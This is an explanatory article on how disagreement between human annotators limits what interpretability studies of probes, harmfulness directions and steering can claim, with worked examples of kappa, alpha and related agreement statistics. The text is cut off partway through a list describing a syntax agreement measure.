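# How disagreement between human annotators limits what interpretability research can claim

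## How interpretability studies depend on human labels

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs, by examining its internals as well as its behaviour. Many of its results match something in the network to a concept people already have a word for, such as sentiment, a grammatical role or harmfulness. For example, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that language models contain a "harmfulness direction", which differs from the direction that governs whether a model refuses a request.

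To find the direction, the researchers started with instructions already sorted into harmful and harmless. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each instruction, averaged the states within each group, and took the difference between the two averages. The claim therefore depends first of all on someone having decided, before the experiment began, which instructions were harmful. Each such judgement is called a label, and the person who makes it is an annotator. Annotators often disagree about what is harmful, and where they do, it is unclear what a direction fitted to their labels represents.

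### What researchers look for inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, and researchers treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first layer of an English–French translation model carries information about the language of the input. Researchers feed that layer's activations to a probe, compare its predictions with the right answers, and adjust its weights to reduce the error. If the information were missing, the error would stay high. Probes are usually linear, with a score for each item of s = w·x + b, where x is the list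 of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. Researchers then test the probe on items they left out of training. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A direction is a line in activation space along which, according to the researchers, a property varies. Researchers can define one using the weights of a linear probe or, as in the harmfulness study, the difference between two groups' average activations.

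An intervention is a change to a model's activations, made to see how the output changes. The researcher may remove a direction, swap in activations from another input, or "steer" by adding a multiple of a direction v, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. Zhao and colleagues appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions. Without steering, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

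A circuit is a set of network components and connections that together carry out a task. One much-studied circuit completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers define the task by a dataset of queries and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

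Single neurons are poor units for this work because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a much longer dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept. For example, a feature might be active on words of praise and little else. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to influence the model's behaviour.

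### Where the labels come in

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept and look for components that match it, which requires labels at the outset. Or they can take the network apart and then work out what each part does, in which case labels tend to come at the end. In practice, labels can enter a study at four points.

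Researchers train probes on labeled examples, often very few. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a harm direction from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) has 55 directions, one for each subcategory of harm, with only ten harmful prompts behind each, so a single doubtful label affects a tenth of the harmful examples for that subcategory.

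Interpretability researchers also score probes against labels. The label a study treats as correct for an item is its reference label, and a probe that disagrees with it is marked wrong even if a sensible person would agree with the probe. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained the same kind of probe on the same model with three safety datasets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are labelled positive with the share of positive items that the probe finds, was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. These results don't show that annotators caused the gap, because the texts also differ, and the BeaverTails labels apply to a question together with its answer, while the WildJailbreak labels apply to a prompt alone. Still, interpreting the 99.1% as a fact about the model requires knowing which labels were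 used.

Researchers need labels to choose the inputs for an intervention. The steering experiment above requires harmless instructions; if some annotators would call one of them harmful, "Certainly" is a defensible answer to it even without steering. The outputs often need labels too. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a co-author explained that the team generally counted refusals by searching replies for standard phrases, and that in the question task "refusal rate" meant the rate of "No" answers. A reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The co-author accepted that the refusal direction may work in a shallower way, by eliciting refusal words.

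The fourth use of human labels is naming a component. A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, but someone still has to read the passages on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "praise". For a circuit, much of the naming happens when the researcher chooses the queries for the dataset.

### Who or what supplies the labels

Labels can come from the way a dataset is constructed, from people or from models, and a single study may use all three. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used all three when testing how far a probe for one property also responds to another.

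For some properties, a rule determines the label, so anyone who applies it gets the same answer. Klein counted a product review as containing negation if it included "not", "never", "no" or another word on a list. Templates also determine the label. Filling the gap in "The ___ fell" with "cup" makes the subject singular, and filling it with "cups" makes it plural. But a rule may not capture the concept. One of Klein's edits changes "doesn't work" to "fails", which removes the listed word but keeps the complaint, and a linguist could argue about whether the negation is gone.

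Researchers use human annotators when no rule can produce the labels they need. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed early language models for eight kinds of linguistic label, five of them taken from OntoNotes, a large corpus of human annotation. One task is to mark Mary as the pusher in "Mary pushed John". Another, with labels from a different dataset, is to mark finer attributes, such as whether the pusher is aware of pushing. Annotators would probably disagree little about the first task and more about the second. A human label records that someone, following some set of instructions, judged the item that way. Another person might judge it differently, and researchers can't check this from a dataset that keeps only one label per item.

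A model judge is a language model that assigns labels in place of people. It can answer the same question about thousands of items, which few projects could afford to have annotators do. Klein used two judges to check edited texts, including restaurant reviews edited to reverse the opinion of the food without changing the opinion of the service. According to the human labels, all 210 restaurant edits achieved this. Both judges accepted only 41% of them, though they were also checking that the text was fluent and free of other major changes. Klein reports that the judges agreed with each other "only poorly to moderately". For detecting negation, Klein replaced the judges with a word list after they missed real changes in a pilot. Some of the judges also came from the same model family as one of the networks under study, so they might make the same mistakes as that network.

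### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if other annotators would give the item the same label, which researchers estimate with agreement statistics such as kappa. It is valid if it measures the concept the researcher names. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as a prerequisite for validity, because a measure that shifts under small, defensible changes cannot support a stable conclusion.

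Reliable labels are necessary, but they don't ensure that a probe detects the intended concept. To fit the harm direction, Llorente-Saguer took harmful prompts from AdvBench and benign ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The label was in effect the name of the collection, so it was completely reliable, because anyone who looks up a prompt's origin will get the same answer. But every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, and only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier that checked only final punctuation separated the classes with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe trained on the raw prompts could therefore have reached a near-perfect score by detecting final punctuation instead of harm.

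Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting, and the direction still averaged 0.982 across 12 models. It also held up on harm benchmarks not used in the fitting. This is good evidence that the direction was not just detecting full stops, but weaker evidence that it was not detecting other differences of style, because the harmful and benign prompts still came from different collections in every comparison. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that such differences can greatly affect probes. They trained probes on similar collections, then replaced the dangerous content of the harmful prompts and kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had scored above 98% on the original prompts but classified only 8% to 37% of the altered ones correctly.

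Reliability also depends on what the researcher varies. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to capture whether a model detects that it is being tested. Two directions built from separate halves of the items were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The cosine fell to 0.37 when Noël changed the wording that announced the test and kept the task text fixed, a problem that repeating the measurement on more items would not have exposed.

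A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still respond to a concept it was not meant to measure, as Klein proves with a simple example. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it complains about it, and let N be the same for the food. Define two scores for service, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N. Under s₂, reviews with good service get 1 or 1.5 and reviews with bad service get 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every good-service review above every bad one, so both have an AUROC of 1, but s₂ also changes when only the opinion of the food changes. Real probes behave like s₂. Klein trained probes for service on data in which the two opinions matched 90% of the time, then looked at the probes on one model that were statistically tied for the best AUROC. Reversing only the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service.

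Validity is hard to judge for a label like "harmful", even without such accidents, because different studies use it to record different things.

| Study | What made an item count as harmful |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | It belonged to a group of instructions collected as harmful |
| Llorente-Saguer | It came from a benchmark of harmful requests |
| *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* | It fell under one of 55 subcategories of harm |
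| Khatri and colleagues | The dataset marked it unsafe, as a prompt or as a question with its answer |

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is unusually explicit about its dependence on labels. Its probes learned from XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" and labels them by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse. These labels are judgements about how a model should behave, and they may not track harm if harmfulness and refusal differ in the way Zhao and colleagues found. On a second benchmark, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation had judged safe. These flags may be errors by the probes, or people might disagree with the moderation on some of the prompts. Tsatsos therefore treats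 the conclusions about that benchmark as conclusions about its labels.

### What a network contains and what it uses

Even if the labels are reliable and valid, a successful probe shows only that the property can be recovered from the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the property. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction between availability and causal use well established. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes one response, which is to prefer simple probes on the grounds that a complex one may infer features the network never uses. Simple probes only partly solve the problem, because a model's activations may well carry a trace of a final full stop whether or not any later computation depends on it, and a linear probe could find that trace.

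Llorente-Saguer found the same limit when studying harm detection. Activations were collected from one layer in two ways, by taking the maximum over all tokens or by taking the last token alone. The two resulting directions were about 73° apart, but both separated harmful from benign prompts well. Removing the last-token direction from the activations changed detection under the other method by at most 0.02 AUROC. The detection scores are therefore no reason to call either direction the model's own representation of harm. A low score is also hard to interpret, since a linear probe on one layer can miss information that the network encodes non-linearly or spreads over several layers.

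Interventions directly test whether a model uses a direction. If steering along the direction reliably changes the output, the direction has some causal influence, although Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. An intervention cannot correct flaws in the labels, because the direction is still the difference between two groups that somebody sorted. If the groups differ in style as well as in harm, moving the activations along the direction changes both. The question task that Zhao and colleagues devised is a stronger test than most, because the output is itself a judgment about harm. But that judgment reflects how the model uses the word "harm", and only annotators' labels can show whether they would use it the same way.

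## Tracing the labels and measuring agreement on them

To find out whether a dataset's annotators agreed, a researcher has to trace the labels back to the people who assigned them, then measure agreement on the original, unmerged labels.

### Tracing the labels

The work goes in this order:

1. Find the paper that introduced the dataset. Later papers may have filtered, relabelled or renamed it.
2. Read the instructions the annotators received. "Harmful" could mean illegal, offensive or dangerous. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that projects commonly add rules while labelling is under way, so early and late labels may follow different definitions.
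3. Count the annotators per item. Often several people label a small shared sample and one person labels each remaining item. The published agreement score then comes from the sample, and nobody knows which of the other items a second annotator would have labelled differently.
4. Find the rule that turned several labels into one, such as a majority vote, a discussion or an expert's decision.
5. Check whether the dataset's makers dropped any items. If they dropped every item on which annotators split, the remaining labels will look unanimous.
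6. Get the unmerged labels, with an identifier for each annotator if possible. If they no longer exist, have new annotators relabel a sample.

Some label sets have little or no published evidence of annotator agreement. According to Artstein and Poesio, the OntoNotes project, whose labels Tenney and colleagues used for probing, trained its annotators intensively but reported only percentage agreement. They also report that the Penn Treebank, an older corpus of parsed sentences, had no agreement test. Such gaps remain common in newer work. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

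Relabelling a sample is often the only way to measure agreement. Artstein and Poesio summarise the advice of Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the alpha statistic, to use at least three annotators, choose them by stated criteria, and have them work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Colleagues on the interpretability project are a poor choice because knowing the study's purpose may lead them to agree. The new annotators should also get the original instructions, since agreement under a different definition is weak evidence about the old labels.

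### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement (Aₒ) is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Here are two possible outcomes when annotators A and B label 100 prompts as harmful or safe.

| | Both "harmful" | Both "safe" | Only A "harmful" | Only B "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced table | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Rare-harm table | 2 | 88 | 5 | 5 |

Raw agreement is 90% in both. But two people who each call 93% of prompts safe will agree on most of them even if they never read one, so raw agreement of 90% is less impressive in the rare-harm table. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

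κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall rate of "harmful" labels but assigned labels without regard to the prompts. If those rates are a and b, then Aₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is the annotators' agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

In the balanced table, each annotator called 50 prompts harmful. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. In the rare-harm table, each called 7 prompts harmful. Chance agreement rises to 0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 0.870, so kappa falls to (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) ≈ 0.23.

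### More annotators, missing labels and other scales

Cohen's kappa requires the same two annotators on every item. Fleiss' kappa allows three or more labels per item, and different people may label different items as long as each item gets the same number of labels. An item's raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. If c annotators label an item and n of them choose a given label, that label contributes n(n − 1) / (c(c − 1)) to the item's agreement. For example, if two of three annotators say "harmful" and one says "safe", one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's agreement is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3. Aₒ is the mean agreement over all items. Aₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all annotations. The formula for kappa stays the same.

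Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends the older Scott's pi, which pools the annotators' rates in the same way. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooled rates for judging reliability. If one annotator is stricter than another, Cohen's kappa partly discounts the resulting disagreement, even though it is relevant to whether new annotators would reproduce the labels. The difference between the two statistics is usually small. In Artstein and Poesio's example with 70% raw agreement, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi is 0.341.

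Krippendorff's alpha also pools the rates, but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the pool. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short form for two annotators and two possible labels, α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁). Here n is the total number of labels assigned, d is the number of items on which the annotators disagreed, and n₀ and n₁ are the number of times they used each label. For the balanced table, α = 1 − (199 × 10) / (100 × 100) ≈ 0.80, and for the rare-harm table, α = 1 − (199 × 10) / (186 × 14) ≈ 0.24.

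Alpha works with missing labels because it uses whatever pairs of labels exist for each item. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four annotators rate 12 items and 7 of the 48 ratings are missing. One item has only one rating, which can't be paired, so the calculation leaves it out.

Alpha can also give less weight to disagreements between nearby ratings, which suits ordered ratings such as harm on a scale from 1 to 5. In Krippendorff's example, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 if all disagreements count equally, 0.815 if the researcher treats the ratings as ranks, and 0.849 if the researcher treats them as evenly spaced numbers. Because this choice can change the result so much, the researcher should make it before computing alpha.

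*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) is a guide to choosing among these measures, organized by type of label. The table below combines its advice with Caban's.

| Labels | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Unordered categories, the same two annotators throughout | Cohen's kappa |
| Unordered categories, three or more labels on every item, always the same number | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some labels missing, or a varying number per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
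| Ordered ratings | Alpha for ranks, or weighted kappa for two annotators |
| Continuous scores | Intraclass correlation, or alpha for numbers |
| Stretches of text, such as names | F1, with one annotator's marks as the reference for the other's |

James's guide errs on one detail by equating Krippendorff's alpha with Cohen's kappa for two annotators and complete, unordered labels. Alpha is closer to Scott's pi. In the example with 70% raw agreement, alpha is 0.344, which doesn't exactly match kappa or pi.

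Raw agreement can be misleadingly high in datasets that allow several labels per item. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, describe three annotators who marked news sentences for 31 types of bias. On one sentence, the first annotator chose two types and the others chose entirely different ones. The average raw agreement was still 89%, because all three had left most of the 31 boxes empty. A long list of harm subcategories would inflate agreement in the same way. Menzner and Leidner recommend looking at each label separately, as well as at any overall score.

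### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out in 1990 that kappa can be low even when annotators agree on nearly everything, and called this a paradox. Researchers still dispute whether a value like the 0.23 in the rare-harm table shows that the labels are poor or that kappa is flawed.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. When one label is very common, annotators can agree on most items without being able to tell the labels apart, so the test is whether they agree on the rare label. Artstein and Poesio show that in such cases kappa is roughly δ / (δ + ε), where δ is the share of items to which both annotators gave the rare label and ε is half the share on which they split. In the rare-harm table this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 0.29, and the exact value is about 0.23. A called seven prompts harmful, and B agreed on two of them. Artstein and Poesio accept that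 most of the labels in such a table may be correct, but argue that it gives little reason to trust the "harmful" labels.

Critics object to kappa's model of chance. Xinshu Zhao (2011), in *When to use Scott's π or Krippendorff's α, if ever?*, argues that the pooled statistics suit only annotators who fill a fixed quota of each label and guess as much as they can. Real annotators mostly read the item and guess reluctantly. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* attributes kappa's odd behaviour to this mismatch. If A and B read every prompt carefully, 87% may be far too high an estimate of how often they agreed by chance.

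A related objection is that kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. Suppose each annotator labels 95% of truly harmful prompts and 95% of truly safe prompts correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of prompts whatever the mix. Kappa will be 0.81 if half the prompts are harmful, but only 0.45 if one in twenty is, even though the annotators are equally accurate in both cases.

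Several alternatives to kappa give higher values when labels are rare. For two labels, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 0.5, so it equals 2Aₒ − 1. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed AC1, which for two labels sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of one label. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) recommends the B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the annotators' totals for each label.

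The next table applies these measures to both examples. Its last column shows the values expected if two people each marked 7% of prompts as harmful at random. The table also reports agreement on each label separately, the remedy Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested. Agreement on "harmful" is twice the number of prompts both annotators labeled "harmful", divided by the total number of times they used that label.

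| | Balanced table | Rare-harm table | Random labels, 7% "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| B-statistic | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Agreement on "safe" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The random column shows a serious problem with the alternatives. AC1 is 0.85 for people who never read the prompts, higher than the 0.80 for the annotators in the balanced table. Menzner and Leidner note more generally that AC1 and PABAK can be positive for independent, skewed guesses. Shankar and Bangdiwala favour the B-statistic partly because it stays close to raw agreement, which is an advantage only if raw agreement is itself a good measure.

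For most interpretability work, the low kappa is the more useful warning. A researcher who fits a harmfulness direction to A's labels would use seven harmful prompts, and B labeled five of them safe. A's labels would work well for a study that needed only safe prompts, since B agreed with 88 of A's 93. Reporting agreement separately for each label shows both facts. The critics are still right that kappa depends on the mix of items, so a kappa of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.81 on another may not show which annotators were better.

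In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on AI harms, kappa fell to zero in some tasks because one annotator gave every item the same label. This follows from how kappa is calculated, which is by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If annotator A labels every item safe and annotator B labels 95% of them safe, both figures are 0.95, so kappa is zero. The study concludes from raw agreement and AC1 that reliability was strong. But where one annotator never used the rarer label, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the two would recognise the same cases of it.

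Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main statistic in advance, since it is easy to pick the most flattering one afterwards. They also advise reporting it with raw agreement and the share of each label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement for model judges, because almost all the answers to some of its safety questions were "no".

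### How precise an agreement score is

An agreement score from a sample estimates the score for the whole dataset, and a confidence interval shows how far off that estimate might be. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The standard large-sample formula for Cohen's kappa gives an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced table and −0.09 to 0.56 for the rare-harm table. So 100 prompts are too few to tell whether the rare-harm annotators agree moderately well or no more than chance would predict. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the rare-harm interval would narrow to about 0.13 to 0.33.

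The rare-harm interval is wide because kappa depends heavily on the two prompts that both annotators called harmful. In bootstrapping, the researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recomputes kappa, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. About 13% of these draws would contain neither of the two prompts, and their kappa would be slightly negative.

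Bootstrapping is also the usual way to estimate the uncertainty in alpha, whose exact distribution is unknown. For Fleiss' kappa, some software reports a standard error from Fleiss' original formula. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* warns against using it for confidence intervals, because the formula assumes that annotators agree only by chance. The formula is suitable for testing whether kappa differs from zero, but that test is of little interest because annotators can agree more often than chance would predict and still be unreliable.

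A small sample of items labeled by more than one annotator is weak evidence about agreement, especially when one label is rare. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough for each label to yield at least five agreements by chance. Two annotators who each call half the items harmful would need 20 items to meet it. If they each called 7% harmful, they would need about 1,020, because they would be expected to agree on "harmful" by chance on only 0.07², or about 0.5%, of the items.

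*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating, even though the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time on a small sample of 28 legal issues and never differed by more than a point. Nearly all the scores fell in one category, so a few differences were enough to make kappa negative.

When a label is rare, researchers can add items that are likely to receive it to the overlap sample. This gives a better estimate of agreement on that label, but researchers then have to reweight the items to estimate kappa for the whole dataset.

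Even a narrow interval accounts only for the choice of items. It treats the annotators as fixed, so a different pair could produce a score well outside it, and the only remedy is to use more annotators.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often use a fixed scale to judge whether an agreement score is good enough. The most familiar comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappa slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They offered no evidence for these divisions. The scale became popular in medical research. Caban calls it a "category error" to use it as a standard of acceptability for model judges.

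Language researchers have more often followed Krippendorff, who in 1980 suggested that values above 0.8 were good and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio note that he offered the 0.67 boundary very cautiously and by 2004 was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". In their experience, only values above 0.8 ensured annotation of reasonable quality, but they acknowledge that corpora with values around 0.7 have been useful, and they doubt that one cut-off can suit every purpose. Caban proposes 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. Setting a higher threshold where mistakes are more serious is sensible, but the specific numbers are still conventions.

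The examples above show that judging agreement by a cut-off can tell readers little. The balanced table scores right at the 0.8 cut-off, but its confidence interval runs from just above 0.67 to well past 0.9. Applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1 would be even worse, because it would rate agreement on the random labels "almost perfect". A cut-off also doesn't show which items the annotators disagreed on, which can affect a probe as much as the number of disagreements. It is better to report the score with its confidence interval and a table of which labels the annotators confused, then argue that the agreement is sufficient for the particular claim.

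### What merging removes

Most of this information is lost when the dataset's makers merge the labels. Suppose two datasets contain the same 100 prompts, each labeled by three annotators, and majority voting gives both datasets the same final labels, with 50 prompts harmful and 50 safe. In the first dataset, every vote was unanimous, so Fleiss' kappa is 1. In the second, every vote was two to one, so only a third of annotator pairs agree. Chance agreement is 0.5, which makes kappa −0.33.

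A majority vote makes labels more stable when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of possible annotators would call a prompt harmful, a panel of three will label it harmful about 97% of the time. If only 60% would, the figure falls to about 65%, and a new panel could easily reverse the label. Agreement between single annotators can therefore understate how repeatable the merged labels are. James points to work by Wong and Paritosh that measures agreement between merged labels directly. A researcher with enough annotators per item can do the same by splitting them into two panels and comparing the panels' votes.

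The choice of rule matters most when a label is rare. In the rare-harm table, counting a prompt as harmful if either annotator labeled it harmful gives 12 harmful prompts, while requiring both to do so gives two. A direction fitted to the 12 would depend mostly on the 10 that the annotators disagreed about. Dropping those 10 would leave two harmful and 88 safe prompts, with perfect agreement.

Researchers can also merge the categories. In one project on the meanings of verbs, agreement rose from 71% to 82% after the researchers grouped similar dictionary senses. Artstein and Poesio caution that grouping labels afterwards is not the same as giving annotators fewer choices from the start. If a dataset's published agreement score is for a five-point harm scale and researchers reduce the scale to harmful and safe for a probe study, the score no longer applies, and they need to recompute it from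 the unmerged labels.

Annotators can also remove disagreement by discussing items. They may correct a slip or notice something they missed, so the final label may well be better. But they may also defer to whoever is more senior or more confident, and their agreement afterwards is not independent evidence. Artstein and Poesio describe a project that reached about 95.5% agreement on word meanings by using professional lexicographers and arbitration, while ordinary annotators on similar tasks managed around 70%. They do not count the higher figure as a true test of whether others could reproduce the labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* also resolved disagreements by consensus, but it reported the agreement scores readers need, from before the discussion.

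## How often annotators agree on linguistic, sentiment and safety labels

The labels that interpretability researchers use have no typical rate of agreement. Projects report raw agreement, kappa, alpha and task-specific scores, and different kinds of score can't be meaningfully ranked against each other. Even two kappas are comparable only if the researchers chose their items in similar ways, because kappa depends on the mix of items.

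### The labels behind edge probing

The eight edge probing tasks that Tenney and colleagues published in 2019 are a useful test case because later studies have reused them. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) ran them on BERT, an early language model, and found information about parts of speech in the lowest layers, followed by phrase structure, semantic roles and coreference.

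Five of the tasks use OntoNotes: parts of speech, constituents (such as noun phrases), named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Dependency labels, which describe how a word relates grammatically to the word it depends on, come from the English Web Treebank. Proto-roles, such as whether someone who pushes something is aware of doing so, come from two smaller datasets. Relations such as cause and effect come from a 2010 competition, SemEval Task 8.

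Hovy (2006) introduced OntoNotes as a corpus "constructed at 90% interannotator agreement". A later handbook chapter, *OntoNotes*, describes agreement of about 90% on each layer of labels as a goal of the project. That goal doesn't show how much agreement annotators reached, and a single figure for the whole corpus doesn't show which layers fell short of 90%.

Sentences that appear more than once in a corpus can show how consistently it was annotated. In *Consistency in OntoNotes*, the blogger jefftk found nine newspaper files containing the sentence "Estimated and actual results involving losses are omitted." "Estimated" is tagged as a past participle in six of them and as an adjective in three, so two copies picked at random would agree half the time. One awkward sentence is weak evidence of the overall rate, but it shows how a disagreement can spread. Annotators of semantic roles considered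 "estimated" only where it already had the participle tag, so the difference in part-of-speech tags led to a difference in semantic role labels.

Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993), in *Building a large annotated corpus of English*, estimated that 3% of the part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank, which uses the same kind of tags as OntoNotes, were wrong. That figure measures error against the correct tags, not agreement between annotators. Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006), in *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, measured agreement under nearly ideal conditions. Two of them, who knew a scheme of 333 tags about as well as anyone ever had, independently tagged some 6,000 words of informal British writing and agreed on 97.4% of the tags.

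Merging the tags into 18 major parts of speech raised agreement only to 98.5%. Of the 183 original disagreements, 106 were about distinctions as basic as noun versus verb. Babarczy and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause. In 53 cases one annotator had slipped or misjudged, and in 59 the right tag depended on facts that were hard to find, such as whether the Medau Society was named after a person. Another 29 involved words like "training", which can be a noun or a participle. They attributed only 15 to vague or inconsistent rules, so better definitions alone would have removed few of the disagreements.

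The original projects measured agreement on the more semantic tasks in different ways. Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005), in *The Proposition Bank*, whose scheme OntoNotes follows for semantic roles, reported a kappa of 0.93 for classifying roles, and 0.91 when annotators also had to decide which phrases had a role. For coreference, Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2012), in *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task*, compared two annotators using the MUC score, which measures the overlap between their coreference links. The score ranged from about 78 to 89 out of 100 across genres of English text. For the SemEval relations, Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *SemEval-2010 Task 8*, reported raw agreement from about 58% for one relation to 96% for another, so an average over the nine relations would hide large differences. Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Proto-Roles*, used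 a single annotator for the main labels of the older proto-role dataset, so no agreement score can be calculated for them.

These agreement rates do not apply directly to a probe. Annotators often had to find the relevant phrase before labelling it, whereas Tenney and colleagues gave the probe the phrase and had it predict only the label. Annotators might agree more often on that easier task. For coreference, the probe's labels could instead be less reliable than the agreement rate suggests. OntoNotes marks only the pairs that refer to the same thing, so the researchers treated every unmarked pair as a negative example. If an annotator overlooked a link, that pair is mislabelled as a negative example in the probe's training data.

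Differences in label quality could also affect comparisons between tasks. In BERT, the layers that helped with relations and proto-roles were spread across nearly the whole network. Tenney, Das and Pavlick left open whether BERT represents these concepts poorly or whether semantic information is inherently hard to localise. Unreliable labels are another possible explanation for the spread, since no layer is especially good at predicting one annotator's idiosyncrasies.

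### A chance-corrected measure for syntax

Dependencies and constituents need a different measure because the annotator produces a tree. Projects usually report the labelled attachment score, which is the share of words for which two annotators chose the same head (the word that the given word depends on) and the same relation. This score is not corrected for chance. Computing kappa with each word's head as a category is not much better. Skjærholt (2014) points out in *A chance-corrected measure of inter-annotator agreement for syntax* that the categories would then be things like "words whose head is word 24", which have no linguistic meaning.

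Skjærholt instead adapts Krippendorff's alpha, which needs only a distance between any two annotations. The calculation has four steps:

1. Remove the words from each tree and keep the relation labels. "I saw the man" becomes a root with a predicate below it, a subject and an object below that, and a determiner below the object.
2. Find the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into another. If two annotators differ only in the label they gave "man", the distance is 1.
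3. Average the squared distances between trees for the same sentence. This is the observed disagreement, Dₒ.
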